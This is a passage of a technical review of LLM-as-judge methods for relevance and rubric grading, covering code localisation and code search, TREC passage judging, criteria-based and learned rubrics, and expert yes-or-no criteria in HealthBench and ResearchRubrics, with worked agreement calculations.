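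In *From Finding to Fixing*, Shi, Yang and Chen (2026) measured how often successful fixes differ. They had three models repair the same bugs under several conditions and compared the fixes that passed the tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked Python issues, one model fixed the same bug at least twice in 1,095 cases. The successful fixes modified different files in 11.6% of these cases and different lines in 39.3%. The share with different functions should lie between the two, since fixes in different files nearly always touch different functions, and fixes in different functions touch different lines.

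These percentages may understate the problem, because two fixes by one model are likely to be more alike than fixes by two developers. However, passing the tests does not prove that a fix is good. Shi and colleagues also read 40 repairs in which a localisation tool had given the agent wrong locations. In 23 of them, the agent made its main edit in the suggested code, and nine of those repairs passed the tests.

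The labels can also be wrong in the other direction, because developers often tidy up other code while fixing a bug. *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (2020) estimates that only 22% to 38% of the changed lines in a typical bug fix contribute to the fix. Much of the rest is documentation and tests. For the code that users run, the upper estimate is 93%, and the paper gives the lower estimate as 60% in one place and 69% in another. If a developer renames a variable in `check_warranty` while fixing the lamp issue, the function becomes a positive example, provided it passes the similarity filter. The rubric would reject it, because the edit makes no progress on the issue.

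Shi and colleagues found that the fixes for 8.2% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified don't modify any existing function. Developers instead added a new function, for example, or changed code outside functions. Such fixes provide no positive examples for a dataset like SweLoc, and Gangi Reddy and colleagues dropped 26 of the 300 issues in SWE-Bench-Lite for this reason.

Even a judge that matched the labels perfectly might not help much with repairs. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Luna which functions or classes the developers had edited, its success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 73.4% to 76.2%. When they instead described the cause of the bug without giving its location, the rate rose to 77.8%. They ran each task only once per condition, so the difference between the two gains may be noise, but the result suggests that a good explanation of why a function needs editing could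 help as much as identifying the function.

### Other meanings of relevance

Code retrieval also includes tasks that don't involve editing code. In code search, a developer describes an operation and wants a function that performs it. The queries average 12 tokens (words or pieces of words) in one code-search benchmark, compared with 460 for the issues in SWE-bench. Issues also usually describe what went wrong rather than what the code should do. In a third task, a developer asks a question about the program and wants the code that helps answer it.

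The three rules need different wording for each task:

| | Which functions must developers edit? | Which function does what the query describes? | Which functions help answer the question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | Decide whether the function is a candidate for editing, given the issue | Decide whether the function performs the operation in the query | Decide whether the function would help someone answer the question |
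| Rule 2 | It is relevant if developers need to modify it | It is relevant if it performs the operation itself; calling or mentioning such a function is not enough | It is relevant if the answer depends on what it does, even if it works perfectly |
| Rule 3 | The edit may solve part of the issue but must make progress | The function may do more than the query describes, but it must perform the whole operation | The function may supply part of the answer but must add something to it |

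The rule on partial fixes changes most, because a function that performs only half of the operation is a poor search result, whereas half a fix is still part of the fix.

Which of the four functions from the shop's website are correct depends on the wording of the query. For the query "calculate the deadline for returning an order", only `return_deadline` is correct. For the question "Why did the site reject a return on the afternoon of 31 March?", both `return_deadline` and `accept_return` help, but `show_return_button` does not, because it has no role in the rejection. Under the SweLoc labels, the correct functions would instead be `accept_return` and `show_return_button`.

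Some evidence suggests that models trained for one of these tasks do less well at another. An embedding model trained on 22 million code-search examples placed all the modified functions in its top ten for 59% of the SWE-Bench-Lite issues, and for 74% after further training on SweLoc. But the model may also have improved because the further training exposed it to long, messy issue texts, so the gain doesn't show how much the difference in what counts as relevant mattered.

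*ContextBench* (2026) applies a broader standard to issues. Experienced developers started from the known fix for each of 1,136 issues and traced the other code needed to resolve it, including code the fix didn't change. They marked an average of about 20 functions and classes per issue. Under this standard, `return_deadline` would probably count because both edited functions depend on it.

These broader labels may also depend less on the choice of fix. For 82 issues with two fixes each, the team traced the necessary code separately for each fix. The overlap (the shared code divided by all the code in either set) averaged 95%. However, the two fixes in each pair had the same meaning but were written differently, so the comparison may include few cases like the lamp issue, where the alternative fix goes in a different function.

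### The missing comparison

No published test appears to compare the three-rule rubric with a generic prompt or with no rubric at all. The FARE team did not vary the rubrics in its ablations, and none of its benchmarks involves judging which code to edit. Its tests on code cover other tasks, such as choosing between two programs, two repairs or two sets of test cases.

The SWERank projects don't fill the gap either, although they word the standard differently from each other. The larger retrieval model in the original project looks for code that "needs to be changed to fix the issue", much like FARE's rubric. SWERank+ instead prompts its ranking model for the functions most relevant to "containing the faults causing the GitHub issue". For the lamp issue, the fault is arguably in `return_deadline`, which the developers did not change. A feature request may involve no fault at all. Neither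 paper reports whether the choice of wording affects the results.

A fair comparison would have one judge assess the same issues and functions three times, once with the full rubric, once with a generic question about relevance, and once with only the names of the two verdicts. The judge should not have learned SweLoc's labels in training. Overall accuracy would be a poor measure because there can be 15 negatives for every positive.

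Reporting each kind of function separately would be more informative. If the rule on partial fixes works, deleting it should make the judge reject more functions like `show_return_button` but barely affect functions like `check_warranty`. For functions like `return_deadline`, the researchers would first need better labels, which they could get by writing the alternative fix and running the project's tests on it.

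## Judges and human labels in code search and text search

Roberts and Roberts (2025), in *Which Programming Language and Model Work Best With LLM-as-a-Judge For Code Retrieval?*, collected people's opinions about relevance instead of inferring it from code changes. The queries were questions a developer might ask about a program's code.

The two researchers chose one open-source library of common data structures in each of five languages: C, Java, JavaScript, Go and Python. The libraries ranged from 144 functions (Python) to 1,409 (Go). A typical query was "what methods are available for a heap data structure?" Three retrieval methods, BM25, CodeBERT and CodeT5+, each returned ten functions per query. BM25 ranks functions by the words they share with the query, while the other two are embedding models.

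Both authors labelled each result as relevant or not relevant. A function was relevant if its code or documentation answered the query. For broad queries, such as the one about heaps, any function that belonged to the data structure counted as relevant.

Four models then judged the same results: Amazon's Nova Lite, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Meta's Llama 4 and a version of Google's Gemini. All used UMBRELA, a general prompt for grading the relevance of a text passage from 0 to 3. Roberts and Roberts counted grades 1, 2 and 3 as "relevant".

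### Agreement between the two authors

The paper contains two kinds of two-by-two matrix that are easy to confuse. Fifteen matrices compare the two authors with each other, one for each combination of language and retrieval method. Four compare a model with human labels from a different dataset. The paper gives kappas but no matrices for the judges' verdicts on the study's own queries.

This is the matrix for Python functions that CodeT5+ retrieved. It compares two people, so it contains no information about any judge.

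| | Other author: not relevant | Other author: relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One author: not relevant | 161 | 14 | 175 |
| One author: relevant | 71 | 89 | 160 |
| Total | 232 | 103 | 335 |

The two authors agreed on 161 + 89 = 250 of the 335 results, or 74.6%. Chance agreement is 50.9%, so kappa is (0.746 − 0.509) / (1 − 0.509), or about 0.48. One author accepted 71 functions that the other rejected, and rejected only 14 that the other accepted, so they seem to have used different thresholds for accepting a function.

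The same calculation gives a human kappa for the other matrices, except the one for CodeT5+ on Java. The paper prints the same CodeT5+ matrix for Java and JavaScript, and its numbers match the percentage printed for JavaScript, so the Java matrix is probably the wrong one. The next table compares the human kappas with the lowest and highest kappas between a judge and the human labels.

| Language | BM25: people | BM25: judges | CodeT5+: people | CodeT5+: judges | CodeBERT: people | CodeBERT: judges |
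|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.46 | −0.06 to 0.25 | 0.48 | −0.05 to 0.23 | 0.35 | −0.09 to 0.05 |
| C | 0.50 | −0.18 to 0.36 | 0.32 | −0.07 to 0.23 | 0.20 | −0.20 to 0.03 |
| Go | 0.32 | 0.01 to 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.00 to 0.13 | 0.40 | −0.15 to 0.09 |
| JavaScript | 0.26 | −0.03 to 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.00 to 0.04 | 0.27 | −0.31 to −0.07 |
| Java | 0.33 | −0.05 to 0.27 | not available | −0.28 to 0.20 | 0.02 | −0.30 to 0.10 |

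Of the 60 kappas for judges, 29 are below zero and only six are above 0.2. GPT-4o mini had the highest, 0.36, on C functions retrieved by BM25, but it scored 0.01 on Java functions also retrieved by BM25.

Roberts and Roberts conclude that in some languages the judges come close to the authors' agreement with each other or slightly exceed it. Measured by kappa, even the best of the four judges exceeds the authors' agreement in only one of the 14 combinations with a usable matrix, Java with CodeBERT, where the authors agreed barely more than chance. Picking the best of four judges after seeing the results also makes the judges look better than they are.

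The four matrices that do involve models come from a second experiment. The researchers took CosQA, a dataset of queries and Python functions with human relevance labels, and automatically translated 9,021 of its functions into C. The judges' raw agreement with the original labels was between 49.5% and 53.9%. The researchers consider this promising because the lowest agreement between the two authors was 49.85%. But that figure is for Java with CodeBERT, where kappa was 0.02, so it is a very weak baseline. The four judges' kappas on the translated code were between 0.02 and 0.06. A judge that always answered "not relevant" would have reached 53.6% agreement, higher than three of the four models. The translation also left gaps in the code, which may have made the functions harder to judge.

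### A prompt written for passages

Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024), in *UMBRELA*, published the prompt as an open reproduction of a method from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. It defines four grades:

- 0: the passage has nothing to do with the query.
- 1: the passage seems related but does not answer the query.
- 2: the passage has some answer, which may be unclear or buried in other information.
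- 3: the passage is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer.

The prompt then tells the judge to consider the likely intent of the search, how well the passage matches it and how trustworthy the passage is.

These instructions are hard to apply to code. Suppose the query is "How do I remove the largest item from a heap?" A function called `pop` does that, but it doesn't state an answer the way a paragraph would, so a judge could justify a score of 1, 2 or 3. It's also unclear what trustworthiness means for a function in a library.

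Merging the grades may have done more damage. A function called `push`, which adds an item to the heap, is related to the query but does not answer it. Under the prompt, it should get a 1, which Roberts and Roberts converted to "relevant". Under their own labelling rule, however, the function would be not relevant, so a judge could follow the prompt perfectly and still disagree with the human label. Text-search researchers usually count only grades of 2 or higher as relevant. Merging does less harm on broad queries, because Roberts and Roberts accepted any function of the right data structure for those.

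The study can't separate these causes from weak models or inconsistent human labels, because it doesn't compare UMBRELA with a code-specific rubric. The study's own labelling rules, including the one for broad queries, are already such a rubric. Running the same judges on the same functions with those rules and with UMBRELA would show how much worse the judges do with the general prompt. Moving the cut-off to between 1 and 2 would test the effect of merging without needing a new prompt.

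The study also cannot show that judges work better for some programming languages than others, because it includes only one library per language and the libraries differ in other ways. For example, 94% of the JavaScript functions have no documentation, compared with 20% of the Java functions.

### The four-level scale in text search

Researchers have compared rubric designs more thoroughly in text search, using data from TREC, a series of search evaluations run by the US standards agency NIST. NIST's assessors grade passages on four levels, and the UMBRELA prompt uses the same levels and copies their definitions almost word for word. The prompt therefore fits these labels much better than it fits code.

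A judge can agree with human assessors on the grades of individual passages (label agreement) or on the ranking of search systems (system-ranking agreement). To measure system-ranking agreement, researchers score each system twice, once with human labels and once with the judge's, and correlate the two rankings. The usual score is nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a system places highly graded passages near the top of its first ten results.

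Upadhyay and colleagues ran UMBRELA with GPT-4o on five years of TREC data. Kappa between its labels and the human labels was 0.31 to 0.37 on the four-grade scale, while the system rankings based on the two sets of labels had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 to 0.99.

*LLMJudge* (Rahmani, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2024) describes the LLMJudge challenge, in which teams competed on this task. The test set had 25 queries and 4,423 human labels, of which 45% were grade 0 and only 9% were grade 3. *Judging the Judges* (Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues, 2025) analyses 42 sets of grades from eight teams. Kappa ranged from 0.06 to 0.29, but Kendall's tau for the system order ranged only from 0.83 to 0.95. UMBRELA with GPT-4o had the highest kappa, yet 24 other sets of grades produced a more accurate system order.

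### Splitting relevance into four criteria

The entry with the highest Spearman correlation used an analytic rubric. Farzi (2025), in *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments*, describes the method. The judge grades a passage from 0 to 3 on each of four criteria, using a separate prompt for each:

- Exactness: how precisely the passage answers the query.
- Coverage: how much of the passage is about the query and related topics.
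- Topicality: whether the passage is about the same subject as the whole query, and not just one word of it.
- Contextual fit: whether the passage provides relevant background.

The judge then receives a final prompt with the query, the passage, the four criterion grades and the definitions of the relevance levels, and assigns an overall grade. For a query about whether larger lobsters become tougher when cooked, one passage stated that overcooked lobster tails turn tough but did not mention size. The judge gave the passage 1 for exactness, 2 for each of the other three criteria, and then 2 overall. The human grade was also 2.

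In the challenge, the criteria method had a kappa of 0.18 and a Spearman correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.29 and 0.98 for UMBRELA. However, the criteria method used Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model than the GPT-4o used for UMBRELA. *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (Farzi and Dietz, 2025) provides a fairer comparison by running UMBRELA on Llama 3 8B, where it had a kappa of 0.19 and a Spearman correlation of 0.99. With the same model, the two methods were about equal on label agreement, and the criteria method was slightly ahead on Kendall's tau, with 0.95 against 0.93.

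Even that small lead may not come from having four criteria. When Farzi used the topicality grade alone as the relevance grade, Llama 3 8B ranked the challenge's systems just as well. The four-criteria method helped more with FLAN-T5-large, a far smaller model, for which tau rose from 0.87 with UMBRELA to 0.92. With Llama 3 8B, the method takes about 5.4 times as long as UMBRELA.

The method of combining the criteria seems to matter too. In another version, a program adds up the four grades and converts the total to a relevance grade using cut-offs tuned on human labels, so that a total of 7 to 9 becomes a 2. In the challenge, this version had a higher kappa than the version with the final prompt (0.21 against 0.18) but a lower tau (0.93 against 0.95). Both versions used the same criteria and criterion prompts, so the difference comes from the last step.

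### Deriving rules from labelled passages

TRUE is a learned rubric because its text comes from examples with human grades. To build it, Dewan, Liu and Shah (2025) sampled equal numbers of passages from each grade and had OpenAI's o1 model explain why each passage deserved its grade. They then had o1 turn the explanations into rules for each grade, under five headings: intent alignment, coverage, specificity, accuracy and usefulness. After three rounds, they gave the finished rules to Llama models, which graded the passages.

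TRUE's kappa was 0.25 on the 2019 TREC data, 0.22 on the 2020 data and 0.20 on the LLMJudge data. Dewan and colleagues don't specify which of their two Llama models produced these figures, so they are hard to compare with UMBRELA's. On each dataset, TRUE's kappa was higher than UMBRELA's with Llama 3 8B (0.11, 0.12 and 0.19) but lower than UMBRELA's with Llama 3.3 70B (0.27, 0.25 and 0.23).

The ranking results do name the model. The table shows Kendall's tau for systems scored by nDCG@10.

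| Model | Method | TREC 2019 | TREC 2020 | LLMJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | UMBRELA | 0.894 | 0.870 | 0.931 |
| Llama 3 8B | Four criteria | 0.871 | 0.871 | 0.952 |
| Llama 3 8B | TRUE | 0.921 | 0.840 | 0.556 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | UMBRELA | 0.869 | 0.911 | 0.946 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Four criteria | 0.856 | 0.927 | 0.952 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | TRUE | 0.857 | 0.919 | 0.845 |

No method did best in every comparison. TRUE did best on the 2019 data with the small model and far worse than the others on LLMJudge, but the LLMJudge results may not be comparable. The label counts that Dewan and colleagues report nearly match the challenge's development set, whereas the other two methods' results come from its test set. The TRUE team also had to match passages by their text, which recovered only 6,327 query-passage pairs. Missing passages could distort the ranking with any rubric. TRUE's poor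 result on LLMJudge is therefore weak evidence against learned rules.

*Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test of labelled examples. They had Claude Opus 5.5 write small programs for each query that grade passages by explicit rules, such as which terms must appear together. On three years of TREC data, showing Claude 16 labelled passages per query raised agreement with the assessors by 0.10 to 0.17 on Krippendorff's alpha. More than half of the gain came from the first four passages, one from each grade. Three passages from the top of a BM25 ranking made almost no difference, probably because they did not cover all the grades. The examples seem to help by showing where assessors drew the lines between grades. Choosing one passage from each grade requires already knowing the grades, so a developer starting without labels might gain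 less.

### Good rankings from generous grades

The criteria method ranks systems almost exactly as people do, but it grades passages more leniently. It gave a 2 or 3 to 60% of the passages in the LLMJudge test set, while human assessors gave those grades to only 27%. Its grade matched the human one on 39% of passages. It was off by two or more grades on 1,009 passages, and its grade was too high on 92% of those.

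These results are compatible because a ranking depends only on differences between systems. Suppose the shop is choosing between three search engines for its help pages, each of which returns ten pages for a customer's question. One judge accepts every relevant page but also half of the irrelevant ones. A second judge accepts any page that repeats the customer's words, and only the third engine tends to return such pages.

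| Search engine | Relevant pages, according to people | Pages the generous judge accepts | Pages the word-matching judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 6 | 10 |

The generous judge is wrong about 9 of the 30 pages but still ranks the engines correctly, because its mistakes raise all three scores and only narrow the gaps between them from two pages to one. With narrower gaps, a small real difference would be easier to miss. The word-matching judge ranks the worst engine first because most of its mistakes favour that engine.

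Averaging each system's score over the challenge's 25 queries also helps, because mistakes that favour a system on some queries can cancel out mistakes that hurt it on others. The nDCG@10 formula also divides each score by the best score possible with the same labels, which offsets some of the inflation.

Strict judges can still rank systems well. One entry from NIST never gave a grade of 3, which the assessors gave to 377 passages, yet its ranking of systems had a tau of 0.94 with theirs. UMBRELA with GPT-4o was also stricter than the assessors overall, and gave only 19% of passages a 2 or 3.

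Smaller models tend to overrate passages. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on versions of the UMBRELA prompt. The models graded 45% to 67% of passages higher than people did, and 5% to 12% lower. Their confidence was nearly as high when they wrongly accepted a passage as when they rightly accepted one, so a developer could not have used it to filter out the mistakes.

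The mistakes also depended on wording, which is more worrying for rankings. When Yu and colleagues added the query to the beginning of irrelevant passages, the Gemma model gave most of them the top grade, while Mistral and Qwen were mostly unaffected. Some judges could therefore give an unfair advantage to a search system that favours passages repeating the query.

Agichtein and colleagues observed an extreme version of this problem. They graded each passage purely by its position in a BM25 ranking and used those grades to score search systems. The resulting order of systems correlated negatively with the human one, because systems that resembled BM25 scored higher. Another crude method, based on embeddings, had low label agreement but a tau above 0.85.

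### Which agreement to measure

A developer who wants to know which of several search systems is best needs a judge that ranks the systems much as human labels do. A small model with low label agreement can be good enough for this. When Farzi and Dietz replaced GPT-4o with FLAN-T5-large in UMBRELA, label agreement (kappa) on the LLMJudge data fell from 0.31 to 0.06, but system-ranking agreement (tau) fell only from 0.91 to 0.87.

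A judge can correlate highly with human rankings over all systems and still misrank the best ones. Challenge entries vary widely in quality, and good systems are easy to tell from poor ones. Every automatic method that Agichtein and colleagues tested was less reliable among the ten systems that people ranked highest than across all entries. A developer choosing between two strong systems should therefore check the judge on systems of similar quality.

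The correlation also depends on how the systems are scored. With Llama 3 8B on the 2019 TREC data, the criteria method had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 for nDCG@10 but only 0.35 for mean average precision, which treats each passage as either relevant or not and takes all the relevant ones into account. *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of search in Brazilian Portuguese, likewise found a judge's labels usable for comparing systems by nDCG@10 but inadequate when the measure was the share of the first ten results that are relevant. A judge's false acceptances show up more directly in a count of relevant results.

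Label agreement matters when someone acts on individual verdicts, for example by using them as training data or deciding which results to show a user. Kappa alone isn't enough for this because it doesn't distinguish false acceptances from false rejections, while the full matrix of grades does. A team that wants to report what share of its search results are relevant needs to know the judge's average bias, since a judge that is too lenient will inflate that share even if it ranks systems perfectly.

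Newer models still fall well short of full agreement with human labels. In the tests by Agichtein and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached an alpha of 0.54 on the 2023 TREC data, from which LLMJudge drew its queries. UMBRELA with GPT-4o had reached 0.49 in the LLMJudge challenge, although on fewer queries and with a different prompt. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from the human labels.

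Label agreement is the relevant measure for the three-rule code rubric because its judge gives a verdict on one function at a time. If a wrong verdict leads an agent to edit `check_warranty`, the judge's ability to rank search systems doesn't help the agent.

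## Yes-or-no criteria written by experts: HealthBench and ResearchRubrics

In code and text search, a judge gives one verdict on a whole function or passage. A medical answer can recommend the right treatment but omit the warning signs and end with dangerous advice, and a single verdict would hide these differences. HealthBench, a benchmark that Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2025, therefore gives each conversation its own list of yes-or-no criteria. For its 5,000 health conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria. Later sections cover how researchers have since reworded some of these criteria and trained models to write similar ones.

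### Points and penalties in HealthBench

For each conversation, a physician listed what a good reply should contain and what it should avoid, and gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points according to its importance. Criteria with negative points describe faults. The judge decides whether the reply meets each criterion, and the points combine as follows:

score = sum of points for the criteria met / sum of all positive points

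Suppose someone writes, "I burned my hand on a pan ten minutes ago. What should I put on it?" and gets the reply, "Hold your hand under cool running water for 20 minutes, then put ice on it to keep the swelling down."

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to cool the burn under running water for about 20 minutes | 8 | Yes | 8 |
| Names at least one sign that the burn needs medical care | 5 | No | 0 |
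| Tells the user to take off any rings | 2 | No | 0 |
| Recommends putting ice, butter or oil on the burn | −6 | Yes | −6 |

The score is (8 − 6) / 15, or 0.13. Without the advice about ice, it would be 8/15, or 0.53. Penalties do not count towards the denominator, so a perfect reply scores 1. A harmful reply can score below 0; one that only recommended butter would get −6/15, or −0.4.

HealthBench keeps such negative scores when it averages over conversations, then limits the average to between 0 and 1. Autorubric, the framework by Rao and Callison-Burch, instead limits each reply's score to that range, so the advice about butter would tie with "I don't know" at 0.

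For a penalty criterion, "yes" has to mean that the fault is present. If the physician had written "does not recommend ice" and attached −6 points, every safe reply would lose points. Autorubric's prompt labels each criterion as positive or negative, but in both cases the judge decides whether the thing described is present. A reply that mentions ice only to warn against it does not recommend ice, so it gets a "no" and loses no points.

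OpenAI compared its judge, GPT-4.1, with physicians on 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations. The macro F1 was 0.709, which *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses as a point of comparison. Guessing would give about 0.5, so the judge did much better than chance but fell far short of full agreement. The comparison is weaker evidence of how well the judge applies the thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for single conversations.

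### Criteria for research reports

ResearchRubrics, by Sharma and colleagues, applies a similar design to deep research, in which an AI system searches the web and writes a long report. It has 101 prompts with 20 to 43 criteria each, 2,593 in total. One person wrote each prompt and its criteria, a second reviewed them until both were satisfied, and a third made final changes. None of the criteria came from a language model. The writers were experts in a looser sense than HealthBench's physicians. They had strong technical backgrounds and worked on subjects they knew, but were not necessarily specialists in them.

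The weights run from −5 to 5. A report must meet the criteria weighted 4 or 5 to be adequate, and a weight of −4 or −5 marks an error that ruins it. Many criteria cover things the user did not ask for but a well-informed reader would expect, such as the side effects of a treatment.

The judge chooses between "satisfied", "partially satisfied" and "not satisfied", which earn all, half or none of the points. The yes-or-no version counts every "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". This is stricter for requirements but more lenient for penalties, because a report that partly commits an error loses half the points on the three-level scale and none in the yes-or-no version.

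Google's system scored highest on both scales, with 67.7% on the three-level scale and 61.5% on the two-level scale. OpenAI's system fell from 66.4% to 59.7%, and Perplexity's from 56.6% to 48.7%. Each drop is half the net weight of the "partially satisfied" verdicts, so these verdicts covered roughly 12% to 16% of the available points.

### Two levels against three

Sharma and colleagues compared nine annotators' verdicts on 303 reports with those of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Macro F1 was 0.72 to 0.76 when verdicts had two levels and 0.53 to 0.57 when they had three. They conclude that partial credit introduces ambiguity without making the scores better at distinguishing between reports, but their comparison does not establish this.

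Random guessing yields a lower macro F1 with three levels than with two. If a judge guesses at random but gives each verdict as often as people do, its precision, recall and F1 for each verdict all equal the share of criteria that people gave that verdict. These shares add up to 1, so macro F1, their average, is 1/2 with two levels and 1/3 with three. The published scores average 0.73 with two levels and 0.55 with three, which is about 46% and 32% of the way from guessing to perfect agreement.

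Merging two verdicts also removes disagreements automatically and cannot create new ones. If a person chose "partially satisfied" and the judge chose "not satisfied", the merged verdicts match. The following invented verdicts on 100 criteria show how large the effect can be.

| | Judge: satisfied | Judge: partially | Judge: not satisfied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person: satisfied | 48 | 8 | 4 | 60 |
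| Person: partially | 8 | 4 | 3 | 15 |
| Person: not satisfied | 5 | 6 | 14 | 25 |
| Total | 61 | 18 | 21 | 100 |

With three levels, the F1 scores are 0.79, 0.24 and 0.61, which gives a macro F1 of 0.55. Merging "partially" with "not satisfied" turns nine disagreements into agreements and raises macro F1 to 0.74, although the original grades from the person and the judge are unchanged. These values are close to the published averages.

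Macro F1 also penalizes a disagreement of one level as much as a complete contradiction, while quadratic weighted kappa penalizes larger disagreements more. On the same invented verdicts, quadratic weighted kappa is 0.56 with three levels and 0.48 with two, so the choice of measure can reverse the result.

The judges in the study never answered a yes-or-no question, so it's unknown whether that format would have made them more reliable. To find out, researchers could have people and judges use each format separately and check which format's scores better predict an independent ranking of the reports.

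Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar pattern on CHARM-100, a set of 100 chatbot conversations that a language model wrote and labeled. Their judge matched the reference label on 87% of conversations for factual accuracy, a yes-or-no criterion, but on only 38% to 58% for the four graded criteria. On the graded criteria, though, it was within one level of the label on 85% to 93% of conversations, and kappa was highest for one of them, naturalness (0.72, against 0.64 for factual accuracy). Only one criterion was yes-or-no, so the effect of the format can't be separated from that of the subject.

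### Examples and expanded criteria

Many ResearchRubrics criteria include a short list of examples in brackets. When a model deleted these lists and left the rest unchanged, macro F1 fell by 1.2 to 2.8 points with two grading levels and by 2.5 to 3.6 with three. Sharma and colleagues present this as a benefit of adding examples, but they tested only deletion. An expert who knew there would be no examples might have worded the rest of the criterion more precisely.

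Graded answers can also serve as examples for the judge. Rao and Callison-Burch had a judge mark students' chemistry answers against yes-or-no criteria, and compared its verdicts with those of human graders. Showing the judge five graded answers raised its accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7% over 819 verdicts. With these examples, the judge corrected 54 of its earlier verdicts but got 32 wrong that had been right.

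Having a model expand the criteria did far more harm. Sharma and colleagues told it to rewrite each criterion as a single sentence of about 100 words, with more facts, examples and definitions, and to add anything missing. With two levels, macro F1 fell by 19 to 22 points to 0.51–0.56, barely better than guessing. With three levels, it fell to 0.37–0.42.

The paper suggests that the expansion changed the meaning and emphasis of the criteria. It probably did this by adding requirements. For example, "Mentions side effects" might become a criterion that also requires the report to list nausea and dizziness, say how common they are and explain when to call a doctor. A report that met the original criterion could easily fail the longer one, while the human labels apparently still reflected the original. The experiment is good evidence against this way of expanding criteria, but it tested only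 one prompt, so it doesn't rule out that a model could improve an expert's wording.

### Writing a yes-or-no criterion

These results, together with the design advice in Autorubric, suggest five steps.

**Each criterion should test one requirement.** Rao and Callison-Burch give "The response is accurate and well-written" as an example of a criterion that combines two. If the answer is no, nobody can tell which half failed, and two judges may disagree about a response that is accurate but clumsy.

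A criterion should name evidence the judge can observe, such as "Cites at least three peer-reviewed sources", rather than require an opinion, as "Demonstrates excellent research" does. The evidence must still fit the criterion's purpose, because a report can cite three irrelevant papers.

A criterion should make clear how to judge borderline cases, by giving a number or an example that narrowly fails. If it lists acceptable examples, it should also state whether others would count. ResearchRubrics tells the judge in its prompt that such lists are not exhaustive.

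A criterion that names three items should specify whether a response with only two of them meets it. If each item deserves credit, it is better to write three criteria and divide the points between them.

**Developers need to decide how to score a criterion that does not apply.** Suppose the burn rubric had another criterion, worth 3 points: "If the reply recommends a painkiller, it tells the user to follow the dose on the packet." A reply that gives only the advice about running water recommends no painkiller. If the judge skips the criterion, the score is 8/15, or 0.53. A "yes" would raise it to 11/18, or 0.61, and a "no" would lower it to 8/18, or 0.44. A judge can also lack the information to decide, for example because an attachment is missing. Autorubric has a separate "cannot assess" verdict for this, and developers can choose to skip the criterion, score it as zero, give it partial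 credit or treat it as a failure.

### Three repairs

Suppose a user asks for a report on whether to replace a house's gas boiler with a heat pump. The first draft of the rubric has three weak criteria, and the table shows how to fix them one step at a time.

| | Costs | Sources | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | "Covers costs thoroughly and clearly" (5 points) | "Uses good sources" (3 points) | "Avoids dangerous advice" (−5 points) |
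| One requirement | Covers installation costs | Supports its estimate of running costs | Encourages the reader to do gas work |
| Observable evidence | States the cost of installing each system | Cites a source for the estimate | Instructs the reader to disconnect or alter a gas pipe |
| Boundary | A figure or range in pounds counts; "expensive" does not | The source is a government body, the energy regulator or a peer-reviewed paper | Describing what an engineer will do does not count, and neither does a warning |
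| Partial fulfilment | A figure for only one system is a "no" | One such source is enough, even if the report also cites weaker ones | One such instruction is enough for a "yes" |
| Not applicable | Always applies | Skip if the report gives no estimate | Always applies; if the report does not mention gas pipes, the answer is "no" |

The finished criterion on costs might read: "The report gives a figure or range in pounds for installing a heat pump and for installing a new gas boiler. Answer no if it gives only one of these, or describes the cost only in words." If clarity and running costs matter enough, they need separate criteria.

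Skipping the criterion on sources is fair only if another criterion requires an estimate of running costs. Otherwise a report could avoid the sources criterion by leaving the estimate out. The draft criterion on safety had the most serious fault, because a judge who read it literally would have taken five points from every safe report.

### What a cut-off discards

Some qualities have no natural boundary between pass and fail. If a rubric requires an estimate of running costs to be within 10% of the true figure, a system trained on the verdicts gets no credit for reducing its error from 300% to 11%.

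The size of the loss depends on the cut-off. If a quality follows a normal distribution and half the responses pass, a perfectly applied yes-or-no verdict has a correlation of 0.80 with the underlying quality. If nine in ten pass, the correlation falls to 0.58, because the verdict doesn't distinguish among the 90% that pass.

Using several cut-offs recovers some of the detail. The rubric could award 2 points for an estimate within 50% and another 2 for one within 10%. This makes a graded scale out of yes-or-no questions. It works well for numbers but is harder to do for elegance or persuasiveness, where the boundaries would be arbitrary. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend yes-or-no criteria where there is a defensible threshold, and ordered levels where the gradations are meaningful.

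A long rubric also loses less detail than a short one. ResearchRubrics has about 26 criteria per report, so total scores can take many values even though each verdict is coarse. But this doesn't help if only one criterion covers the quality that matters most.

### Judges and people on individual criteria

Three other studies compared judges with people one criterion at a time, but a model wrote the criteria in all three. *BLUEX v2* (Santos, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) graded answers to Brazilian university entrance exams. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) assessed solutions to mathematical problems. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) assessed plans for machine-learning research.

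| Study | Basis for the criteria | Verdicts compared | Kappa, judge and people | Kappa, two people | Judge's main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santos and colleagues | Official exam answers | 200 | 0.64 and 0.69 | 0.82 | Too lenient |
| Xie and colleagues | Correct and flawed solutions | 664 | 0.76 | Not given | Not given |
| Goel and colleagues | Published papers | 10 for each of 200 plans | 0.10 to 0.25 | Not given | Too strict |

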